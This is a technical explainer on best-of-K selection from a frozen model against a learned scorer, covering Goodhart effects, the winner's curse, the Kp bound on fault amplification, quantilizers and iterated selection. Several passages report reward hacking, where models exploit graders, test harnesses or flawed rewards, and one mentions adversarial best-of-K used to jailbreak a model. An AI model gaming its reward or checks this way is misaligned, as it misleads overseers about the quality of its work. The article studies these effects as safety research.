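# Best-of-K selection against a learned scorer: when choosing once from a frozen model is safe

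## What is best-of-K selection, and how can a high score mislead?

Best-of-K selection is a way to get better text from a language model without changing the model. The model writes K answers to the same prompt, a second program scores each one, and the user keeps the answer with the highest score. Papers usually call this best-of-n or best-of-N, and some call it rejection sampling or reranking.

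Suppose someone asks a model why bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. The model drafts sixteen answers, so K is 16. The drafts differ because a language model chooses each next word partly by chance. Some correctly explain that starch recrystallises faster in the cold. Others give dry air as the cause, and one ends up giving advice about freezers. The scoring program rates all sixteen, and the person who asked sees only the one with the highest score.

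The model that writes the drafts is the teacher, and it is a frozen teacher if nobody updates it in response to the scores. Researchers call it the base policy or reference policy, where "policy" means a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs. The drafts are the candidates. The scoring program is a learned scorer, a neural network trained to predict quality, and the number it gives is the proxy score. This score stands in for true quality, which is what the person wants in an answer that is correct, clear and to the point.

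No scorer can pick a good answer the teacher never wrote. If the teacher gets the bread question right once in a thousand tries, a set of sixteen drafts will contain a right answer less than 2% of the time. The probability that the teacher gives to good outputs is called its coverage.

True quality is hard to measure. A sum or a piece of code may have a known correct result, but judging answers to open questions means asking people, which is slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained much smaller proxy scorers on labels from this "gold" model, and could then measure both the proxy score and the "true" score for as many outputs as they liked. They acknowledge that this setup leaves out any gap between the judges' verdicts and what people really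 want.

### How a scorer learns from comparisons

Most learned scorers for text are reward models, and most reward models learn from pairs. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked this way with summaries of Reddit posts. They paid labellers to read a post and two summaries and choose the better summary, and they collected more than 64,000 such choices. Then they took a language model that could already summarise, added a final layer that outputs a single number r, and trained it so that differences between the numbers predicted the labellers' choices:

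$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, people should prefer each half the time. If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, but this does no harm in best-of-K selection, which uses only the ranking.

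A scorer of this kind is most reliable on outputs like the ones the labellers compared. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger scorer did fairly well on such outputs. When they swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, it rated the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with labellers nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the scorer rated the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

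The results were much worse when the team trained a summariser hard against an earlier version of the scorer. People liked the summaries better at first, then less, and eventually the scorer tended to give higher scores to the summaries people judged worse. The scorer had learned from comparisons of a fairly narrow range of summaries, so its training hadn't corrected its errors on the strange texts it now scored highest. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls.

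### Where the method came from

The summarisation paper also contains an early, modest use of best-of-K selection with language models. Stiennon and colleagues tested how strongly they could select with different scorers before the summaries stopped improving. They drew many summaries, kept the one each scorer ranked highest, and asked people to judge the results. Selection by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary, peaked at a smaller K than selection by the reward models, and at a much lower quality.

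A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, and drew 4, 16 or 64 answers per question. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the team instead used reinforcement learning against the same scorer, the figure was 58%. They suggested that best-of-64 did better because 64 attempts visit many more websites and the scorer can judge what they found with hindsight. The scorer had also trained mostly on unselected answers and on answers picked by best-of-K selection, which may have made it harder to exploit with best-of-K selection than with reinforcement learning. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes the method as perhaps the most widely used way to improve a model's answers at the moment of answering.

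### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The problem with selecting on a stand-in was known before language models and is now called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, traces the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Scott Garrabrant argued in a 2017 essay that the name covers at least four different mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally.

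In the **regressional** form, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high error. Two of the bread answers are equally good, but one wins because it opens with a phrase that the scorer overrates. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this hardly seems to be what the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it is very wide. That may be right historically, but this is the one effect that occurs in every round of best-of-K selection.

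**Extremal** effects occur when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the scorer may learn that longer is better without limit, and then a rambling answer ten times the usual length scores highest. They had seen models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that typical outputs avoid extremal effects. This matters a good deal for a frozen teacher because its drafts are typical by construction.

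**Causal.** A proxy and a goal may be correlated only because something else causes both. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality, but padding a poor answer doesn't improve it. Manheim and Garrabrant use this category only when someone intervenes by acting on the proxy or its causes. Choosing among existing cases with a mistaken causal picture can lead to regressional or extremal effects, but not causal ones. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, treating causal effects as a generalisation of regressional ones. The stricter usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes picking the longest of sixteen drafts from training a model to write long ones. Length is an example of a structural criterion, which tests an output's form, such as its required parts or number of tool calls, without judging its content.

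**Adversarial.** Another agent can exploit the measure for its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them. WebGPT carried a milder risk. Its labellers judged answers partly by the sources quoted, and Nakano and colleagues warned that this gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that would convince a labeller, even if they didn't reflect the evidence fairly. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but Lambert describes current models that exploit graders and test harnesses under reinforcement learning instead of solving the task. A frozen teacher gets no reward from the selection, so the selection gives it no incentive to do this, though it may have learned to exploit scorers in earlier training.

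### The winner's curse

A simple calculation for the regressional kind shows how far a winning score can mislead, even when nothing unusual is happening.

Suppose a scorer rates sixteen drafts of exactly equal quality, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.77 points above the truth on average, because the winner is the draft whose error happened to be highest. The average overestimate is 0.85 points with three drafts and 3.24 with a thousand. This growth is slow. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the expected maximum of K such draws never exceeds √(2 ln K).

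This is the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that it affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value, even if each estimate is unbiased. The same bias has been known in machine learning since at least 1993, when Thrun and Schwartz found it in programs that learn by taking the maximum over estimated values, according to *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026).

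Real drafts differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula for the split. Leaving aside any error that all the candidates share, the winner's score overstates its true value on average by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across candidates, κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (the 1.77 above), and h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. Let true quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point. Then σ is about 1.41 and h² is one half. The winner of sixteen scores 2.5 points above the average draft, and its true quality is 1.25 points above. The other half of the lead is error.

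The winner is better than an average draft, but by less than its score suggests. Whether that matters depends on what the user needs the score for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments, separates the overestimate from regret, the loss from not having chosen the truly best option. Regret depends only on which option someone picks, so the person with the bread question can accept an inflated score. But a developer who reports the average winning score as a measure of quality is making a mistake. Running the same scorer again won't reveal it, because a learned scorer normally repeats its errors on the same text. A fresh judgement would reveal it if its errors were unrelated to those of the first.

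Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so drawing more candidates never lowers expected quality. Gao and colleagues derive this for normally distributed quality and errors that are either normal or small and bounded. In their own experiments, however, true quality fell past some point as the proxy score rose, so either the errors have a different shape or another Goodhart effect is involved. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart.

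### Three ways to use the same scorer

A scorer has to score more or less extreme candidates depending largely on where the next candidates come from, and there are three practices to compare.

The simplest form is one-shot selection, in which a frozen teacher writes K drafts, the scorer picks one, and the process stops there. In iterated selection, the developer collects the winners for many prompts and trains a student model to imitate them. The student then writes the next set of drafts and the scorer picks again, so each round builds on the last. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself in many small steps, each of which makes high-scoring outputs slightly more likely. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-K selection as a search close to the original model, whereas in reinforcement learning every step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Errors in the scorer can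 therefore build up from step to step, which can't happen in one-shot selection because it has only one step.

Researchers measure how far these methods move a model's outputs by comparing each output's probability before and after. An output's density ratio is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the teacher. Suppose a teacher gives only two answers, A and B, each half the time, and a scorer rates B higher. If we draw two answers and keep the higher-scoring one, we keep A only when both draws are A, which happens a quarter of the time. We keep B the other three quarters of the time, so the density ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for B and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for A.

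KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) turns these ratios into one number, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selected outputs:

$$0.75 \ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.13$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. If nothing changes, it is zero. If B came out every time, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69. OpenAI considers someone who keeps sampling until an output falls into a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability, so sampling until an answer is in the teacher's top tenth gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

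KL divergence is the usual measure of selection pressure, meaning how far selection moves the outputs away from the teacher's own distribution. It can also be used to limit that shift. In their reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from each summary's score a constant times the logarithm of its density ratio. A summary that had become ten times as likely as under the original model therefore lost 2.3 times that constant. They did this partly to keep the model near texts that the scorer could still judge.

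But KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes far more likely. One-shot selection prevents this because it can make an output at most K times as likely as it was under the teacher, a limit that reinforcement learning lacks.

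## How far can one selection move the outputs of a frozen model?

One-shot selection from K drafts makes no output more than K times as likely as it was under the frozen model. The proof is short and assumes only that the scorer picks one of the drafts.

Take a fault that would matter, such as a bread answer that tells the reader to cut off the mould and eat the rest. Suppose the frozen teacher gives this advice with probability p. A single draft avoids it with probability 1 − p, so K independent drafts all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^K. At least one draft therefore contains the fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The scorer can pick a faulty draft only if there is one to pick, so

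$$P(\text{selected draft has the fault}) \le 1-(1-p)^K \le Kp$$

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The two limits are nearly equal when faults are rare. If p is one in a thousand and K is 16, they are 1.59% and 1.6%.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove the Kp limit slightly differently. They were studying how many samples from one distribution it takes to imitate another, and they needed a limit on how much any selection among the samples could change the result. The chance that the first draft is faulty and also wins is at most p. The same is true of each of the K drafts, so the chance that the winner is faulty is at most Kp. This proof doesn't require the drafts to be independent, only that each has the fault with probability p.

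### Why the scorer doesn't matter

Block and Polyanskiy let the selection rule depend on the samples "in any way", so the scorer could be excellent, broken or hostile. A hostile scorer does the most damage because it picks a faulty draft whenever one appears. If each draft is faulty with probability p, the selected draft is then faulty with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^K. If the scores are unrelated to the fault, the probability of selecting a faulty draft is still p. If the scorer always ranks faulty drafts last, one is selected only when all K drafts are faulty.

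Adding criteria doesn't raise the limit. Suppose a developer discards drafts over 300 words, then drafts without a source, and then picks the highest-scoring draft that remains. This procedure still returns one of K drafts. The extra criteria may make the fault more or less common, but they can't raise its probability above Kp, however badly the developer chooses them.

More draws loosen this limit. If all sixteen drafts fail the length test and the system writes sixteen more, K becomes 32. Some systems keep drawing until a draft passes, so they have no fixed K. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) analyse this procedure under the name "rewind-and-repeat" in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a draft passes with probability w, the system needs 1/w draws on average, and every passing output becomes 1/w times as likely. For example, if only one draft in ten thousand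 passes, each passing output becomes ten thousand times as likely.

The limit also fails if the system rewrites the winner or merges two drafts, since the final text may be something the teacher would almost never write. And p has to describe the teacher with the prompt and sampling settings that people actually use. An attacker can find a prompt that makes bad answers more common, or can draw many drafts. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-K selection with an adversarial scorer is an effective way to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to produce what its developers tried to prevent. An attacker who draws ten thousand times has a 63% chance of getting an output whose probability is one in ten thousand.

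### Expected harm

Faults differ in how much damage they do, and the same argument covers this too. Give every possible output a harm, which may be zero but not negative. The harm of the selected draft is one of the K drafts' harms, so it can't exceed their sum. The expected value of that sum is K times the average harm of a single draft, and so

$$E[\text{harm of the selected draft}] \le K \times E[\text{harm of one teacher draft}]$$

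Suppose one draft in ten thousand contains a mistake that costs the reader £50, and the others cost nothing. The teacher's average harm is then half a penny per answer. If the scorer picks one of K = 16 drafts, the average harm is at most 8 pence, however it picks. Nobody has to know in advance which drafts are harmful or why, as long as the teacher's average is low.

The bound of K times the teacher's average harm depends on harm never being negative. If half the drafts do £1 of harm and half do £1 of good, these cancel out, and the average harm and the bound are both zero. Yet a hostile scorer could choose a harmful draft nearly every time.

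### Counting over many prompts

A fault that is rare on any one prompt may still be likely to appear at least once in a service with many users. If the mould advice has probability one in a million, best-of-16 selection can raise it to at most 16 in a million. Over 100,000 prompts, this allows up to 1.6 expected cases, compared with 0.1 for the teacher alone. If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one case is about 80% at the 16-in-a-million limit and under 10% without selection.

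A developer who wanted to guarantee no more than 0.1 expected cases at K = 16 would need a teacher with a fault rate below one in 16 million. Rates this low are hard to check, because even 95% confidence that a fault is rarer than one in a million requires examining about three million drafts and finding none.

The expected number of faults adds up over prompts even if the prompts are related, but the damage may not. In the discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers*, a commenter warns that if an AI trades stocks every day, correlations between days can compound the harm. An odd trade that does nothing once could be ruinous if repeated five days running. With K = 16, each day's selection can make that trade 16 times as likely, so five selections can make the whole run up to 16^5, or about a million, times as likely. For harms that depend on a combination of m outputs, the factor can reach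 K^m.

### The average shift, in nats

The factor K describes the largest change in any output's probability. The average change, measured by KL divergence, can be calculated exactly for plain best-of-K selection if no two drafts can tie in score.

To derive it, rank all the teacher's possible outputs by score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given output. For a random draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's u is below some value t only if all K drafts are below t, which has probability t^K. Differentiating gives the density ratio at u, which is K u^(K−1). At K = 16, the very best outputs become 16 times as likely, while an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The average of ln u for a winner is −1/K, so averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

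$$\text{KL} = \ln K + (K-1)\left(-\frac{1}{K}\right) = \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-K outputs from the frozen model's outputs is ln K minus a correction of just under one nat. OpenAI remarks that ln K is a natural first guess because best-of-K selection is roughly like taking the top 1/K of the distribution. No way of choosing among K drafts can exceed ln K, since selection can make an output at most K times as likely.

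| K | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million fault | Expected cases in 100,000 prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 in a million | 0.4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 in a million | 1.6 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 in a million | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 5,800 |

The last row comes from OpenAI's comparison with reinforcement learning. Summarisers trained that way could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-K selection would need a K of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of K, OpenAI considers best-of-K suitable for small amounts of optimisation. Between K = 16 and K = 60,000, however, the highest possible fault rate in the table rises more than three thousandfold, while the KL divergence rises only about fivefold.

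Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound for language models, although many papers have treated it as exact. A language model's outputs are discrete, so the same text can appear more than once among the drafts. In the earlier example of a teacher with two equally likely answers, selecting the better of two draws gave a KL divergence of 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. Once the better answer has appeared, further draws can't improve on it, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula rests on the assumption that a better output can always be found, so it keeps rising with more draws and the gap grows without limit.

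The formula's error is tiny when repeated outputs are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2K(K − 1)δ. At K = 16 and a δ of one in a million, this is about 0.0005 nats, and most long answers have probabilities far below one in a million. But when the team asked Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula had a large error even at a K of about 20. The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that different outputs always have different scores. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), Mroueh later reached similar bounds without that assumption. The error was fairly harmless because it made papers overstate how far best-of-K selection had moved the model for the improvement it gave.

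A rare fault can become much more common even when the KL divergence is low. If someone retrained the teacher to give the one-in-a-million mould advice a tenth of the time and otherwise behave as before, the KL divergence would be 0.1 ln(100,000) + 0.9 ln 0.9, or about 1.06 nats. Best-of-16 selection has a higher KL divergence, 1.84 nats, but can't raise the rate of the same fault above 16 in a million.

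### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a closely related guarantee for a different problem, that of AI systems pursuing a badly specified goal as hard as they can. Her alternative, presented at a workshop in 2016, is the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a base distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

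A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of actions, so each of those actions becomes 1/q times as likely and the rest are never chosen. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution (10 times for the top 10%, 100 times for the top 1%). With q = 1/K, this is the same worst-case guarantee as for best-of-K selection. The bound relies on the same assumption as the one on expected harm above. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends the idea to decisions over many steps, states this assumption as an unknown cost that is never negative and has a bounded average under the reference distribution.

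Quantilization also makes better use of that guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy does better under these assumptions. If we know only the average cost, all of it could come from the action whose probability has grown most, so the guarantee depends only on the largest density ratio. If that ratio is capped at 1/q, the expected score is highest when every action in the top fraction q is at the cap. Best-of-K selection reaches its maximum ratio only at the very top of the score range. With K = 16, the winner comes from the top sixteenth only 64% of the time.

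KL divergence favours best-of-K selection instead. The rewind-and-repeat procedure of Beirami and colleagues gives the same distribution as a quantilizer if its threshold falls exactly at the cutoff for the top fraction, and their formulas allow a direct comparison. The last column gives the chance that the selected draft scores higher than a fresh draft from the teacher.

| Selection rule | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a higher score |
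|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| Random pick from the top 1/16 | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% |
| Random pick from the top 16% | 6.3 | 1.84 | 92.0% |

At equal KL divergence, best-of-16 selection gets slightly higher scores than a quantilizer but can make a rare fault two and a half times as common as the quantilizer can. The quantilizer is the better choice for someone mainly worried about a rare fault that the scorer rates highly. Best-of-K selection is easier to run, though, and another commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as simpler and almost as good.

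A clever system couldn't get round a quantilizer by filling the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action, provided the actions are sampled from a trusted distribution. The variations would have to share whatever probability that distribution gives the dangerous action as a whole. Similarly, p in the Kp limit should be the combined probability of every wording of the mould advice, since the probability of any single wording will look reassuringly low.

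Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In a pinball game, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as unwanted. Systems trained to maximise the score exploited its flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer also clearly beat a model that simply copied the human demonstrations on one task, which involved a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that model on the other two. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the guarantee covers. Best-of-K selection from a frozen teacher doesn't have this problem because the final output is one of the teacher's own drafts.

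Carey also considers the case where the unmeasured part of an outcome can be good as well as bad. If the good is at most c, there is still a guarantee, but the worst case is lower by (1/q − 1)c. If there is no limit in either direction, the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy the base distribution without selecting. MIRI adds that the choice of base distribution is critical. A teacher that already does a lot of harm is a poor starting point, because a limit of sixteen times that harm gives little protection.

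### Common faults and the question of quality

The Kp limit is useful only when Kp is well below one. Suppose 30% of the teacher's drafts wrongly blame dry air for stale bread. At K = 16, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one draft contains this mistake, and a scorer that rates the explanation highly could select it for almost every reader. For a fault in 10% of drafts, the chance is 81%. A consistent bias, like the preference for longer summaries that Stiennon and colleagues found in their scorer, is enough to cause this even if no one built the scorer to be hostile. Reducing K to 4 doesn't help much, since the dry-air mistake could still reach 76% of readers. The remedy for a common fault is a better teacher or a scorer that detects the fault.

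Nor does the limit show that selection improves anything. It applies to good outputs as well as bad ones, so it is a ceiling on improvement too. Aminian and colleagues give another ceiling, based on KL divergence. If true quality runs from 0 to some maximum R, selection can raise its average by at most

$$R\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$$

This bound is 56% of the whole range at K = 4 and 96% at K = 16. From K = 20 onwards it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. The same inequality limits how far average quality can fall, but that limit also becomes uninformative at K = 20.

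Whether true quality rises or falls depends on the scorer's errors. The scorer's squared error is never negative, so its average on selected drafts can be up to K times its usual level. The guarantee for true quality in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* includes an error term that grows with √K. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, average true quality changes direction at most once as K grows, whether it starts by rising or falling. In every case, a rare fault with probability p per draft has probability at most Kp in the selected draft.

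## How does repeated optimisation against the same scorer differ from selecting once?

One round of best-of-K selection makes an output at most K times as likely as it was under the frozen teacher. If a student learns to copy the winners and the same scorer then selects among the student's drafts, the factor of K applies again. After T rounds, an output can be up to K^T times as likely as it was under the teacher.

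With a perfect student and no tied scores, we can work out the whole distribution. In the derivation of the KL formula, u was the fraction of the teacher's outputs that score lower than a given output, and the winner of K drafts had a u below t with probability t^K. A perfect student writes drafts distributed exactly like those winners, so the same is true of each of its drafts. The best of K student drafts falls below t only if all of them do, and the probability of that is

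$$(t^K)^K = t^{K^2}$$

Two rounds of best-of-K selection give the same distribution as one selection from K² teacher drafts. Each further round multiplies the equivalent number of drafts by K, so T rounds are equivalent to one selection from K^T drafts. At K = 16, five rounds are equivalent to one selection from 1,048,576 drafts.

| Rounds at K = 16 | Equivalent single K | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a top-scoring fault with p = one in a million |
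|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.3 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.1 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 12.9 | 65% |

The fault in the last column could be the advice to cut the mould off the bread, if the scorer ranks it above everything else. Hardly anyone would notice it for the first three rounds, but after the sixth nearly every reader would receive that advice.

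Many rounds of selection teach the student a scorer's mistake only if the mistake puts an output at the very top of the ranking. An output at the 99th percentile of the teacher's drafts becomes about 14 times as likely after one round and 20 times as likely after two, but the third round practically eliminates it. Selecting once from sixteen drafts returns an output from the upper part of the scorer's ranking, while many rounds return the output it ranks highest. Iteration is well worth doing if that output is an excellent answer, but if it ranks highest because of a mistake in the scorer, the student learns to produce it anyway.

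Five perfect rounds of best-of-16 equal one selection from 1,048,576 drafts, but they need only 80 drafts per prompt, plus the training. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity deliberately. Its student repeatedly learns to imitate best-of-2 selection from an earlier version of itself, and twenty perfect rounds of that would equal the same single selection. In a summarisation experiment, the proxy score kept rising under this scheme, whereas students that imitated a single round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off. At a given KL divergence, repeated and single rounds scored about the same, as the identity predicts. The experiment measured success by the proxy score, so it doesn't show whether the summaries kept getting better.

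### What the exact calculation leaves out

The calculation treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose the winning drafts on a few hundred prompts open with a confident line about what scientists agree on. Training on these drafts makes that opening more likely on every prompt, including ones where the teacher would never have used it. When the teacher stays frozen, the winning draft for one prompt has no effect on the drafts for the next.

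*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of spread in models that handle images as well as text. The researchers took a model trained on examples, applied reinforcement learning with a flawed automatic reward, and checked the answers separately for correctness. The reward and the separate check diverged as training went on. Some models settled on templates that earned a high reward regardless of the input. The reward gains were concentrated on answers that the separate check rejected, so the flaw was more than a harmless inaccuracy.

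Generalisation of this sort can also produce outputs that the teacher would almost never write. Suppose the teacher would use a trick on a given prompt once in ten trillion drafts. Five perfect rounds at K = 16 would raise that to about one in ten million, and the trick would need eleven rounds to become common. But a student that has learned the trick on other prompts can use it on this one immediately.

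It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models that DeepSeek built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, exploited flaws in the tests 0.4–0.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, did so 12–16% of the time. All of their later training differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Pairs of models from other companies differed in the same direction.

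A few exploits selected in an early round may also make later cheating more likely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most ready-made models showed little tendency to exploit a faulty reward. Training them on examples that included some cheating before reinforcement learning made them cheat more later, and the size of the effect depended strongly on the share of cheating examples. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception and hardly cheated. These were small models on a narrow task, but if a few exploits win the first round of iterated selection, the model is likewise trained on some cheating before further optimisation.

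K^T can also err in the opposite direction, exaggerating how much good a later round can do, because a real student may not keep enough variety for the next selection to work with, as a perfect one would. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses the finding that, at large K, best-of-K selection gives worse results after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's comparison

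In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran best-of-K selection and reinforcement learning against the same scorers. Their GPT-3-family models are now very old, but few experiments change the method while holding the scorer fixed. A 6-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of human raters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The model producing the answers had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

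They found that the average gold score followed a simple curve for each method. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the teacher, the gains over the teacher were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α describes how much the scorer helps at first, and β how strongly its errors count as optimisation continues. Both differ between methods and depend on the scorer's size and training data. Under the best-of-K formula, true quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to the teacher's level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if quality peaked at K = 100, the gain would disappear at a K of about five million. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality returns to the teacher's level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues doubt that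 this formula holds near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

The team chose the best-of-K formula after seeing results only up to K = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats, the formula still predicted the new gold scores well. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger scorers did better, and α and β changed smoothly enough with size to allow predictions about untested scorers. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the scorers hardly did better than chance. A larger teacher, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller teacher's.

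These are averages over many prompts, and the results for individual prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scorer picked "A sponge" from ten drafts, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred drafts, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 drafts, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

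Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning is a more dangerous way to use a scorer than best-of-K selection. At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning over-optimised more slowly, but it also improved true quality more slowly. Aminian and colleagues mention other work in which best-of-K selection often gave better win rates for a given KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Training can change a model in ways that raise the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the scores and barely raise the KL divergence.

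Compared at equal proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher. Training may therefore give better results for someone who can measure true quality and stop at the peak. Without that measurement, there is more reason to prefer one-shot selection, because K still limits how common a rare fault can become.

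They also tried subtracting a KL penalty from the score during training. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy scores but did not measurably raise gold scores, and its effect was much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings.

True quality can also rise and then fall without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a model directly on people's comparisons. Models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the runs with the loosest limits on that movement performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The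 reinforcement learning formula above fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-K shape, fitted about equally well. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) returns to these laws.

### A comparison with image models

A more recent paper found that training can outperform selecting once. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with a version trained by reinforcement learning using an object detector as the reward. For each of 398 new prompts, a separate vision-language model picked the best of sixteen images from the original model. The selected images were correct less often than single images from the trained model. The gap was 9.3 percentage points when two automatic judges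 both had to approve, and 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks by human judges.

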